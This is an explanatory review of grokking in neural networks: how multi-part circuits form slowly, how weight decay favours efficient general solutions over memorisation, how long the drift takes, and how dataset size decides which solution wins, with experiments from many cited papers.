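If all the factors in the product model start at exactly zero, they never change, because every gradient is zero. The same seems to hold for an induction circuit in which neither head exists yet. In an appendix to their study of modular addition, Nanda and colleagues consider three ways such a circuit could begin to form.

The network is unlikely to learn the circuit mainly by drifting at random until it happens to have half-formed versions of both heads, which gradient descent then completes. A working circuit occupies a tiny region of all possible weights, and the modular addition network made steady progress long before it generalised.

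Another possibility is that the parts form one at a time because the early ones are useful by themselves, as a patch of light-sensitive cells was useful before the eye had a lens. A previous-token head might form first for this reason, and the induction head could then build on it. This is plausible for ordinary text, where the previous word helps a lot in predicting the next one. But Nanda and colleagues also trained a transformer on random symbols with one repeated stretch, and it formed an induction circuit even though the previous symbol there gives no information about the next unless the network can already recognise the repeat.

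Nanda and colleagues found a third explanation the most convincing, and named it after the "lottery ticket" idea that a large random network already contains small sub-networks that happen to be useful. A head that attends equally to all earlier positions passes on a little information about the previous one. An induction head could make slight use of this information, and its gradient would then slightly favour a better previous-token head. In the product model, this corresponds to starting the factors at 0.1 rather than zero. Nanda and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and expect that each of the three explanations plays some role.

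### Sparse parity

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task in which knowing only part of the answer doesn't help. The input is a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, and the network has to discover which k. Someone who knows all but one of those k numbers can still only guess the label, because the missing number is equally likely to be +1 or −1. With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets, and trying a wrong set doesn't reveal which of its members are right.

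About k·log(n) examples contain enough information to identify the k relevant numbers out of n, but finding them takes much more computation. When the labels are noisy, a broad class of methods that includes gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as n raised to some multiple of k. Barak and colleagues found that ordinary networks come close to this limit. They tried 15 network designs on strings of up to 30 numbers, with up to 4 relevant ones. Given a suitable step size, every design solved the task in fewer than 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Almost all showed a long plateau followed by a fast drop.

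The network can beat blind guessing because the first gradient is already slightly larger on the relevant inputs. Take a ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. It is active when more of the inputs are +1 than −1, so it takes a majority vote. The gradient on input i depends on how strongly this vote correlates with the label multiplied by input i. That product contains k − 1 inputs if input i is relevant, because it cancels out of the label, and k + 1 if it is irrelevant. A majority vote correlates more with a product of fewer inputs, at least when k is even. Barak and colleagues call this difference in gradient a Fourier gap. It shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), which for n = 31 and k = 4 is less than 1%, and detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples.

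So two quite different processes could take a similar number of steps. Training might try out sets more or less at random until it hits the right one, or it might slowly amplify this faint signal. The experiments favour amplification:

- In a million runs, none finished much earlier than the typical run. Random guessing would have produced some lucky early finishes.
- Networks that started from the same weights but saw different examples finished at similar times.
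- Wider networks stopped getting faster beyond a certain width, whereas more guesses in parallel should keep helping.
- The weights moved steadily away from their starting values during the plateau, in a pattern that training on pure noise did not produce.

Barak and colleagues also analysed a network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own group of inputs with one relevant input per group. The average gradient on a relevant weight equals the product of the relevant weights in the other groups, so dx/dt = x^(k−1) when all the relevant weights equal x. The researchers proved that for k of at least 3, the network's error is at least 49% for almost all of training, a share that approaches 100% as the groups get larger.

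In most of these experiments the network got new examples at every step and had nothing to memorise, but training and test error still plateaued together. When Barak and colleagues reused a small set of examples, with weight decay, the network grokked. Nanda and colleagues found the same with repeated sequences. With fresh data, both losses dropped sharply together, while with a fixed set of 512 sequences, test loss fell long after training loss. Grokking therefore seems to need a general solution that forms slowly and a memorising solution that forms quickly. Memorising is probably fast because a wide layer of random neurons already responds differently to almost every example. The network can then fit the labels mainly by adjusting its output weights, which is closer to the case K = 1.

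### When part of a solution earns credit

Two tasks can depend on the same number of inputs and still take very different amounts of time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four relevant inputs out of d, each +1 or −1:

z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The first function is sparse parity. A network can learn the second one input at a time, even though it looks more complicated. The network can find the first input from the term z₁ alone. Once it uses z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes the second input easy to find, and so on. Abbe and colleagues call this function a staircase. With d inputs, a network learns it in about d steps, compared with about d³ for the single product. For 100 inputs, ignoring constants, that is a hundred steps compared with a million.

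Abbe and colleagues measure this difference with a number called the leap. It is the largest number of new inputs that any term of the function adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows as d^(leap − 1), or as d if the leap is 1. Adding the intermediate term z₁z₂z₃z₄ to a product of eight inputs lowers the leap from 8 to 4, and the conjectured number of steps from about d⁷ to about d³.

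They illustrated this with a function that has terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs, each including all the inputs in the previous term. The test error fell in stages. The first input took roughly d steps to find, the next two groups of four took roughly d³ steps each, and the last group of five took roughly d⁴.

The proof covers much less than the conjecture. It applies only to two-layer networks trained one layer at a time on normally distributed inputs, to a limited family of functions, and to leaps that get larger as training goes on. It also assumes a new example at every step, and Abbe and colleagues expect that reusing examples would reduce the data needed. Correlations between the relevant variables make such functions easier to learn, according to work summarised in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026).

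The leap makes the hypothesis more precise. The delay in learning a general solution should depend mainly on how many parts have to line up before any of them lowers the loss, and much less on the total number of parts. The modular addition circuit is probably somewhere between a solution whose parts each help on their own and one whose parts help only once they all line up. A single frequency already scores the right answer slightly above the others, so each frequency can lower the loss separately, but the parts within a frequency still have to match.

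### From one plateau to the next

A saddle point is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss could still go down in some direction. In the product model with two or more factors, it is the point where all the factors are zero. Training that starts close to a saddle point moves away from it slowly and may then come close to another one. The loss curve alternates between plateaus and sharp drops as the network learns increasingly complex functions. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, and learning the staircase functions is one example.

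Theorists have established this explanation for solutions that appear late and suddenly only in fairly simple cases. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for linear networks and for two-layer networks on specific data, and describes the full course of training in deeper networks as an open problem. Rawal and DeWeese analysed only the first plateau. They found that when a network with a single output leaves that plateau, several features grow together in fixed proportions instead of being learned one after another.

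Most of this theory assumes small starting weights, but Liu and colleagues found in *Omnigrok* that large starting weights can cause grokking. The two are compatible if most of a large starting weight matrix is irrelevant to the rule and its useful component is small, as in the rank-one model. But *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) argues that in larger and noisier networks, the simple dynamics this theory describes are mixed with effects that involve very many weights at once. It cites an account in which grokking is a collective transition of this kind, with no sequence of saddle points. Noise also helps training escape some saddle points, although the time spent near them can still make up most of a run, as *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes.

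### Gradual growth or a final jump

In everything described so far, the parts grow gradually but the loss doesn't show it, as Barak and colleagues found for parity and Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition. Dong (2026) argues instead, in *The Kinetics of Training*, that parts useful by themselves form early, but the last missing ones have to fall into place together in a single chance event, and getting all but one of them right gives no benefit. The rate of such events would fall exponentially with the number of missing parts, as in the formation of crystals.

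Dong's main toy experiment used small two-layer transformers and a version of sparse parity. At certain points in a stream of random bits, the network had to give the parity of K bits from a short preceding window. Dong first trained networks on some of the K parts, then measured how long they took to learn the full task. When three parts were missing, the median time was 4,550 steps for a three-part task, 6,225 for a four-part task and 5,412 for a five-part task. So the time depended mainly on how many parts were missing and hardly on the size of the finished circuit. These medians are very uncertain, though, and their 95% intervals all contain the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps.

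The result is consistent with both explanations, because the product model makes the same prediction without any chance event. In that model, three small factors take about 9 time units to grow, whether or not the product also contains two finished factors.

Dong also removed attention heads from Pythia, a family of public language models with copies saved throughout training. The tests covered three model sizes, five training stages and seven abilities, such as copying and subject–verb agreement. (Dong counts 120 combinations, although 3 × 5 × 7 is 105.) In 32 combinations, the model had the ability and at least two heads were individually necessary for it. Removing one of these heads left a median of 17% of the ability, while removing a random other head left all of it. If the necessary heads had contributed equal shares, between 50% and 83% should have remained, but all 32 cases fell below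 that. In 22 cases, at most 25% remained, which met a stricter criterion Dong had set in advance.

This is evidence that the heads depend on one another, but it is weaker than it looks, because Dong counted a head as a part only if removing it destroyed the ability. A large loss was therefore partly built into the selection. The test also provides little evidence about how the circuit formed, because setting one factor of a product to zero destroys the output even if all the factors grew slowly together. In the largest models, no single head was still necessary at the end of training, because several heads did the same job.

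The timing of individual runs is a better test. If the parts grow steadily, runs with the same settings should finish at similar times. If the circuit forms by chance, the waiting times should vary as widely as those of radioactive decay, where a long wait doesn't bring the event any closer. In Dong's experiments, finishing times varied by only about 7% when the task was easy and were close to the decay pattern when it was hard. Dong's explanation is that the parts grow steadily when each batch is large enough to reveal the faint signal in the gradient, and that the circuit forms by chance when it isn't. This would reconcile the two pictures, but so far only Dong's experiments support it. When Barak and colleagues trained with batches of 128 examples, the starting weights largely determined the finishing time.

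The hard cases in that comparison came from another task, in which the network had to add K earlier symbols modulo 64. Dong later discovered that the task had a shortcut that needed only two earlier symbols, whatever the value of K. The networks learned the true sum for K = 2 and the shortcut from K = 3 upwards, so Dong withdrew the estimate of how much training time each part adds that relied on these cases. The median time to learn was 300 steps for K = 2, rose to 1,738 for K = 3 and then fell to between 900 and 1,200 for K = 4 to 6. When a solution with fewer parts was available, the networks learned it first, even though it gave wrong answers on some inputs.

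The crystal theory also assumes that, before the circuit forms, the random steps of SGD explore the available settings thoroughly enough (mathematicians call this mixing) for the standard theory of rare escapes to apply. Dong says nobody has proved this for transformers. *The Kinetics of Training* has a single independent author, and its boldest claims need replication by someone else.

Even on Dong's figures, the final jump looks small in real language models. In the parity task, one more missing part multiplied the waiting time by more than 11. In Pythia, estimates of the same multiplier range from about 1.3 to 2.7, depending on the method. The induction head took about 1.24 times as many training steps as the previous-token head to reach half strength. Using this ratio, fixed in advance, to predict the timing in six other models gave a median error of 5%. Parts that arrive in such a regular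 order probably each reduce the loss somewhat on their own, as in a staircase.

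## How weight decay favours the general solution

Slow growth explains why the general solution comes late, but not why a network learns it at all after memorising its training data. By then the network gets every training example right, so learning the general solution can't improve its training accuracy. It can still lower the loss if the loss includes a penalty on large weights and the general solution needs smaller weights than memorising does.

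### Efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this idea into a theory. Their loss is

loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) × P²,

where P is the parameter norm and α is the strength of the penalty. Once every training example is right, training settles where a slightly larger norm would add as much penalty as it saves in cross-entropy.

Suppose the network contains two circuits that fit the training data equally well. One needs a norm of 10 to put the right answer ten logits ahead, and the other needs 20. The penalty is 50α for the first and 200α for the second, so the network can lower its total loss by relying more on the first. Varma and colleagues call the first circuit more efficient, because it gets larger logits from the same norm.

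In their account, the memorising circuit forms quickly and the general circuit forms slowly but is more efficient. Training then moves norm from one to the other, and test accuracy rises when the general circuit's logits outweigh the memorised ones. (Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data.)

Varma and colleagues tracked the general and memorising circuits in one randomly chosen run of a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113. By step 200, training accuracy was perfect and the weight norm was at its peak. Over the next 1,300 steps, the norm fell while the logits from both circuits rose, so the network was using its weights more efficiently. Test loss began to fall around step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. To separate the circuits, they counted the part of the logits that matched the trigonometric formulas as general and the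 rest as memorised. They warn that this overstates the general circuit, because both circuits give high scores to the right answers on training data.

### A simulation with two circuits

Varma and colleagues tested whether efficiency and speed are enough to produce grokking by building a simulation with almost nothing else in it. Each circuit is a fixed table of answers. The general table is right everywhere, while the memorising table is right on the training data and confidently wrong on the test data. Training changes only how strongly each table counts. The two strengths add together in favour of the right answer on training examples and oppose each other on test examples.

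In the simulation, a general circuit exists alongside the memorising one, is more efficient, and is slower to learn. At equal strength, the general circuit has a norm of 1 and the memorising circuit a norm of 2. To control how fast each circuit is learned, Varma and colleagues made its strength a product of two numbers, as in the product model with K = 2. One number starts at zero. The other starts at 0.005 for the general circuit and 1 for the memorising one, so the first gradient is 200 times weaker on the general circuit than on the memorising one.

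| Version | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | Nothing | The general circuit starts to grow around step 2,500 and replaces the memorising one. Test loss falls late, and total norm falls too. |
| General circuit less efficient | Its norm is 4 instead of 1 | It never grows, and test loss stays high. |
| Equal speed | Both circuits start alike | Test loss falls together with training loss, with no delay. |

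Varma and colleagues didn't simulate the remaining case, in which no general circuit exists, but clearly nothing in the network would ever give right answers on the test data.

The simulation shows that the three ingredients are sufficient for grokking. It can't show that real networks have them, because Varma and colleagues chose the efficiencies and speeds by hand. They list as an open question why general circuits develop more slowly, which the need for parts to line up would explain.

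### What the penalty does to products

The product model also shows how weight decay treats a circuit with many parts. Suppose a circuit's output w is the product of K positive factors. The average of K positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean, so for the squares of the factors

(x₁² + … + x_K²)/K ≥ (x₁² × … × x_K²)^(1/K) = w^(2/K).

The smallest possible sum of squares is therefore K·w^(2/K), and the circuit reaches it when all the factors are equal, so weight decay evens out the sizes of the parts. For example, 9 and 1 have the same product as 3 and 3, but their squares add up to 82 instead of 18.

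Weight decay also affects whether a network uses one circuit or several. If two circuits each produce half of the output, the weight decay penalty is 2K·(w/2)^(2/K), which is 2^(1−2/K) times the penalty for a single circuit.

| Factors | Least cost of output w | Cost if the output doubles | Cost if two circuits share the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w² | × 4 | × 0.5 |
| 2 | 2w | × 2 | × 1 |
| 3 | 3w^(2/3) | × 1.59 | × 1.26 |
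| 4 | 4w^(1/2) | × 1.41 | × 1.41 |
| 5 | 5w^(2/5) | × 1.32 | × 1.52 |

When each circuit has one factor, the weight decay penalty is smallest if the work is spread over as many circuits as possible. With two factors, sharing the work doesn't change the penalty. With three or more, sharing increases it, and the penalty is smallest when one circuit does everything. Circuits with many parts therefore tend to do either all of the work or none of it.

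Varma and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits of unequal efficiency. They assume that multiplying all the weights of a circuit by c multiplies its output by c^κ, as in a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases. If κ is 2 or more, the solution with the lowest loss uses only the most efficient circuit. If κ is below 2, it uses a mixture in which more efficient circuits are stronger. Their simulation used κ = 1.2. According to the formula, the general circuit is then eight times as strong as the memorising one.

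The theorem assumes the circuits give identical logits on the training data. Circuits that use different frequencies don't meet this assumption, because each frequency separates the correct answer poorly from a different set of wrong answers. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that a network should add numbers with a single frequency.

This penalty doesn't disfavour solutions with many parts, at least when the output has to be large. For an output of 10, the penalty is 100 with one factor, 20 with two and about 13 with four. For an output of 1, the order is reversed, and the penalty is four times as large with four factors as with one.

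### The drift among solutions that fit

After memorisation, the gradient of the training loss is close to zero, but weight decay keeps acting on every weight. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) shows what happens next in a model with only two weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example, but only w₁ = w₂ = 1 gives the right sum for every pair of numbers.

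Musat started the model at (−1, 1). The data gradient always changes both weights by the same amount, so in about ten steps it moved the model to about (0, 2), which fits the example. Weight decay then shrank the larger of the two weights, while the data gradient kept restoring their sum. Over a few hundred steps, the model moved along the line of fitting solutions to (1, 1), the one with the smallest norm. With weaker decay, it stayed closer to the line but took longer.

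Musat proves that larger networks move in a similar way when the steps are infinitely small and the decay is close to zero. The weights stay near the set of solutions that fit and move along it in the direction that lowers the norm fastest. The proof assumes a squared loss, a smooth network and enough weights to memorise everything. In small networks trained on modular addition, the actual updates matched this direction most closely during grokking.

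Musat also isolated the drift's effect on the first layer of a two-layer network by assuming that the second layer always adjusts immediately to the first. Simulating the first layer under this assumption reproduced the delay and the circular embeddings. So a small weight penalty can be enough to line up the embedding with the rest of the circuit, even when the network already fits its training data.

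Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a similar result for a wide range of smooth losses. They stress that it concerns only optimisation, so it guarantees that the norm falls during the slow phase but not that test loss does. The theorem also requires the weights to stay bounded when there is no decay. This excludes cross-entropy on data that the network can fit perfectly, where the weights would grow forever, and therefore many of the standard grokking experiments.

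Another limitation is that the drift only goes downhill, and the product model shows how it can get stuck. Suppose a memorising circuit with output m costs 4m², a general circuit has K equal factors of size x, and the two outputs have to add up to 1. With K = 2, the total cost is

4(1 − x²)² + 2x²,

which falls as soon as x rises above zero. With K = 3 it is

4(1 − x³)² + 3x²,

which first rises from 4 to 4.06, at x ≈ 0.25, and then falls to about 2.7 at x ≈ 0.9. A network that has only memorised is therefore at a local minimum when the general circuit needs three or more factors, even though a cheaper solution exists. The general circuit needs a head start from the random starting weights or from the early steps of training. This fits the "lottery ticket" explanation that Nanda and colleagues preferred for how circuits begin.

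### When a smaller norm is not the rule

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network can switch suddenly from one kind of solution to another even though the norm of its weights shrinks smoothly. The proof concerns networks with very large starting weights and very weak decay. Such a network fits its data almost immediately, with little change in the direction of its weights, and behaves like a linear model whose features are fixed by the random starting weights. Weight decay then shrinks the norm exponentially.

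If A is the size of the starting weights, the change happens at a time of about ln(A)/λ. *Toward Demystifying Grokking*, a set of slides by Hu, a co-author of the paper, gives the exact statement for classification. The network still computes the early solution at 0.999 times that value, but at 1.001 times it satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest possible margin at its norm, where the margin is the right answer's lead on the hardest training example. Solutions that aren't the best overall can also satisfy first-order conditions, so the proof doesn't rule out the kind of trap found in the product model.

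Hu's clearest example is a multiplication table for the numbers 1 to 3 with four of its nine entries missing. The model represents the table with products of weights. Early in training it fits the five known entries and puts 0 in the gaps, and later it fills the gaps correctly with 2, 2, 4 and 9. Here the penalty on the weights acts as a penalty on tables that need many independent patterns. A multiplication table needs only one, because every row is a multiple of the first.

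The same theory predicts failures. Hu gives the example of a two-layer linear network whose late solution favours rules that use few inputs. The network groks when the true rule uses only three inputs, but when the data suit the early solution better, test accuracy falls late in training, which Hu calls "misgrokking". Weight decay favours solutions with a small norm, so it helps only if the true rule has a smaller norm than the alternatives in that particular network.

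Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks*, look for conditions under which the slow phase lowers the error on new inputs. They study gradient descent with weight decay and a squared loss in a broad class of networks, and split the error into three parts: how well the training set represents the task, how well the network fits the training set, and how much the network's predictions vary between a training example and nearby inputs. The network can fit the training set well while its predictions still vary a lot in this way. If training then stays near solutions that fit the training set for long enough, and the network's output scales in roughly the right way with its weights, their bound on the variation shrinks and the network generalises late. Their analysis doesn't identify which circuits produce this delayed generalisation.

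### How long the drift takes

With step size η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ if the data gradient doesn't counteract the decay. After n steps, the weight is about e^(−ηλn) times its original size, so it shrinks by a factor of e about every 1/(ηλ) steps.

In the run that Varma and colleagues followed, η was 0.001 and λ was 1, so the unit was 1,000 steps, and the network generalised after a few thousand steps. Nanda and colleagues' network had the same unit but began to generalise only after about 10,000 steps. The formula therefore gives only the scale of the delay.

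Kim (2026) worked out in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* which part of the drift affects test error. Some changes to the weights alter the predictions on training examples, and the data gradient corrects these quickly. Others don't alter the predictions on any input, so they can't affect test error. The delay comes from changes that alter the predictions on new inputs but not on training examples. In Musat's model, changing the difference between the two weights is a change of this kind. The data gradient can't affect that difference, so only weight decay shrinks it to zero.

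For linear models trained with momentum, Kim derives a delay of roughly

(1 − β)/(ηλ) × ln(initial size / negligible size),

where β is the share of the previous step that carries over into the next, and the sizes are those of the component that has to disappear. This holds when the penalty is part of the loss. If the training procedure shrinks the weights directly, outside the momentum calculation, the factor 1 − β disappears. With β = 0.9, the delay is then ten times as long for the same λ. On modular addition, the delay grew almost exactly in proportion to (1 − β)/(ηλ). But Kim's formula treats the useful directions as fixed, whereas a network learning modular addition has to create new features, and it doesn't cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

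*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* relates the delay to how far the norm has to fall. The predicted delay scales with the logarithm of the ratio between the squared norms at memorisation and after grokking, divided by the rate at which the weights shrink. This ratio ranged from 7.5 to 28.5 in the experiments, but because of the logarithm, the predicted delay at a given shrink rate is only about two-thirds longer at the top of that range than at the bottom.

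The paper reports 293 training runs, in which the delay was inversely proportional to the decay strength (R² = 0.97) and to the learning rate (R² = 0.92). In 15 runs on sparse parity, the norm was higher at the end than at memorisation and there was no delay, as the law predicts. Forecasts made at memorisation were off by 35% on average. Plain SGD never grokked at settings where AdamW, which applies weight decay directly to the weights, grokked reliably.

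The law seems to describe these runs well, but its proof is weaker. The proof treats the network as nearly linear around a fitting solution. The paper estimates that this requires a width well above 2,000, but the networks had a width of 128. The proof also requires the weight norm to fall for any delay to occur. That is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' run with weight decay, in which the weights were still growing when test loss began to fall.

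### What became of *Omnigrok*

*Omnigrok* introduced the idea that the speed at which the weight norm shrinks determines how soon a network groks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trained networks at a series of fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and found that test loss was low in a middle range of norms. A network that starts above this range soon fits the training data with a nearby solution, but it generalises only once something brings its norm down. In a small network that learned to imitate another from 100 examples, the number of steps to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, while the number of steps needed to fit the training data didn't depend on it.

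They used this picture to produce grokking where it doesn't normally happen. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights. The network fitted the training images quickly, but its test accuracy improved much later. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000. With the full set of reviews, training and test loss depended on the weight norm in similar ways, so generalisation wasn't delayed. A network that predicted a property of molecules showed a late drop in test loss without weight decay, so something else in training must have had a similar effect.

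Networks that learn arithmetic grok even with ordinary starting weights. *Omnigrok* explains this by proposing that the right weight norm depends on the embedding. For addition with p numbers, the rest of the network has to sort on the order of p² separate cases when the embeddings are random, but only about p once they are well organised. Starting weights that suit the random embedding are therefore too large for the organised one.

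Efficiency may explain why holding the norm fixed almost removed the delay on arithmetic. If the norm can't change, the network can lower its loss only by getting better logits from the same norm, so training pushes it towards efficient circuits from the beginning.

Later work kept the time scale but explained the cause differently. Boursier and colleagues describe their theorem as a formal version of the two phases in *Omnigrok*. Varma and colleagues agree that large starting weights can make the general solution slow to learn on images, but they expect the slowness on arithmetic to have a different cause. Hu objects that the norm alone can't determine whether a ReLU network without biases generalises, because multiplying all its weights by the same positive number doesn't change which answer gets the highest logit. In the theory of Lyu and colleagues, the important change is in the direction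 of the weights, and it happens once the norm has fallen far enough.

### Too little decay and too much

If decay only set the pace, more of it would always be better. The product model shows why it isn't. With three equal factors and a penalty of strength λ, each factor changes at the rate

dx/dt = (1 − x³)x² − λx.

While x is small, its growth rate is about x(x − λ), which is negative whenever x is below λ. Factors that start at 0.1 take about 9 time units to grow without decay, 13 with a decay of 0.05 and 25 with a decay of 0.09. If the decay is above 0.1, they shrink to zero and the circuit never forms. If it is above about 0.47, even a finished circuit collapses.

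A circuit with more parts needs each part to start larger. With K factors, each has to start above roughly λ^(1/(K−2)) for the circuit to grow. At λ = 0.01, that threshold is 0.01 with three factors, 0.1 with four and about 0.22 with five. With two factors, the circuit grows from any positive starting size as long as λ is below 1. So in this model weight decay never speeds up a many-part circuit that trains alone. It helps only by penalising a competing memorising solution.

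In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) found the corresponding rise and fall in a transformer with about 12,000 weights. The transformer learned addition modulo 10 from 80 of the 100 possible sums, and Ootani counted a run as successful if the transformer got at least 70% of the other 20 right at some point.

| Weight decay | Successful runs | Mean of best test accuracy | 1/(ηλ) in steps |
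|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.42 | – |
| 0.01 | 27% | 0.40 | 33,000 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 0.82 | 3,300 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.02 | 330 |

(Ootani gives ten runs for each setting, which can't produce a rate of 27%. It matches the 81 successes in 300 runs that the paper reports elsewhere at the same decay.)

The last column suggests that a decay of 0.01 barely helped because training was too short. Training lasted at most 7,500 steps (1,500 passes through the training data at five steps each), which is less than a quarter of the natural unit of time at that decay, so the weights had little time to drift. The failure at 1.0 fits what the product model predicts for too much decay, but Ootani didn't check whether the parts of the circuit had shrunk to zero. These runs are also better evidence about whether a network generalises than about long delays before it does, because training accuracy was never far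 ahead of test accuracy during the transition.

Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, tested the range of weight decay in more detail, using a larger network (820,000 weights) trained on addition modulo 97. Below a decay of about 0.016, hardly any runs grokked. Between 0.1 and 2.0, about 90 to 100% did, and the time to grok fell from 1,090 epochs to 83. At a decay of 10, training collapsed and all the attention heads had identical patterns.

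These times are close to what the drift predicts. At a decay of 0.1, 1,090 epochs is about 10,000 steps, and 1/(ηλ) is also 10,000. But making the decay 20 times as strong shortened the delay only 13-fold, so the delay isn't exactly inversely proportional to the decay.

The lower threshold depends on the network. Verma found thresholds of 0.051 for a plain multilayer network and 0.037 for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time. The threshold probably also depends on how long training lasts, since a slower drift might still reach the general solution in a longer run. The upper limit also varies between networks. At a decay of 1.0, the small transformer grokked reliably, but one with 85 million weights collapsed within 3,000 epochs.

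Strong decay can also damage a solution after the network has learned it. Verma continued 20 runs to 20,000 epochs, five at each of four strengths. All five at a decay of 0.1 still generalised at the end, compared with four at 0.5, three at 1.0 and four at 2.0. With so few runs, the differences between strengths could be due to chance, but some networks lost the general solution while the decay stayed the same.

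### Removing the decay after grokking

If weight decay leads a network to the general solution, the network might still need it to stay there. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, tested this on a small transformer that read strings of brackets and had to track how many were open at each position. Xu trained it on only 50 strings with a weight decay of 1.0 until it grokked, then continued training from that point with different amounts of decay.

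| Decay after grokking | Test accuracy | Parameter norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 17.7 |
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 0.982 | 15.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.985 | 14.3 |

Without decay, the norm grew to more than two and a half times its value in the unchanged run, but the network kept the algorithm it had learned, and accuracy was less than one percentage point lower. This makes sense if the general solution already fits the training data, because the data gradient then doesn't push the network back towards memorising, though the gradient can still enlarge the logits.

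Weight decay did change how the network stored its information. Xu tested how well a linear formula could predict the number of open brackets from the network's internal activity. The formula explained 85% of the variation with the decay unchanged and 99% without decay. A small neural network could predict the number almost perfectly in both cases, so the decay had made the information harder to extract with a linear formula but had not removed it.

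Across four kinds of task, all 24 of Xu's runs with weight decay grokked, and none of the 24 trained without it from the start did. Xu's conclusion that weight decay drives the compression of the network after grokking, and not generalisation itself, therefore goes too far. The better reading is that these networks needed decay to reach the general solution in the time allowed, but hardly needed it afterwards.

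Xu also measured how much the data gradient and weight decay each moved the attention weights in the direction in which those weights were changing most. On the bracket task, the gradient supplied 98% of the movement before grokking but only 5% at grokking, when weight decay supplied the rest. On SCAN, the task of translating commands such as "jump left twice" into sequences of actions, the gradient's share fell from 89% to 0.2%. Weight decay became the main source of movement at about the time the networks generalised, as the drift account predicts, although on the bracket task the gradient's share later rose again to 87%.

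## How much data is enough

Weight decay favours whichever solution fits the training data with smaller weights, and with very little data that is probably the memorising one. Storing five sums should take smaller weights than building a circuit that can add any two numbers. Varma and colleagues argue that weight decay comes to favour the general solution as the training set grows.

Suppose we finish training a network with weight decay, then add one example to its training set and train again. On average, the new network can't be more efficient than the old one, because otherwise it would also have had a lower total loss on the old training set. A general solution already gets the extra example right, so it doesn't have to change, but a memorising solution almost always gets it wrong and needs more weight to store the answer. As data is added, the general solution's efficiency stays the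 same while the memorising solution's keeps falling. The critical dataset size is the training-set size at which the two are equal.

In an illustration with invented numbers, a general circuit needs a squared norm of 400 to put the right answer ten logits ahead, while a memorising circuit needs 0.4 for each example it memorises.

| Training examples | Squared norm, memorising | Squared norm, general |
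|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| 1,100 | 440 | 400 |
| 4,000 | 1,600 | 400 |

The critical size is 1,000 examples. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles the penalties for both memorising and the rule, so it does not change the critical size. With 1,100 examples, switching to the rule reduces the penalty by only 40, compared with 1,200 when there are 4,000 examples. This may partly explain why grokking takes so long when data is scarce, although Varma and colleagues list the steepness of the increase in grokking time as an open question. If the whole table had only 900 entries, memorising would have the lower penalty even if the network trained on all of them.

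### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues derived four predictions from this argument and tested them on addition modulo 113. They used full-batch training, so sampling noise did not affect the results.

They predicted that only the memorising solution would become less efficient as data is added. To check this, they needed networks that contained just one of the two solutions. For the memorising solution, they trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorised. For the general solution, they trained on large parts of the table and checked that the trigonometric formulas accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They then compared networks with similar logits for the right answer. The memorising networks needed a larger norm when they had more examples to store, while the general ones needed the same norm regardless of the number of examples.

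The random starting weights also made a large difference, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the general ones. Random labels may make memorising real sums look less efficient than it is. A network can store a + b and b + a as a single fact, but not if their labels are unrelated.

Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if it continued training on few enough examples, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums, then continued training on subsets of seven sizes between 390 and 1,494 sums, with ten runs per size. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy collapsed on the smallest subsets. With 800 to 1,000 sums, some runs ended with test accuracy of about 70%.

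This is the best evidence that the amount of data determines which solution weight decay favours. If the rule were only hard to find, a network that had already learned it should keep it. Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result well either, because it usually happens when a network trains on new examples, and Varma and colleagues only removed examples.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that the strength of weight decay wouldn't affect the final accuracy after ungrokking. The accuracy curves for different strengths almost coincided. They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, and on most of them the transition again came at the same dataset size for every strength.

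The remaining prediction was semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy when the two solutions are about equally efficient. Under the theory this is possible but not certain, since the network might instead settle entirely on one solution. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random starting weights, ten at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training.

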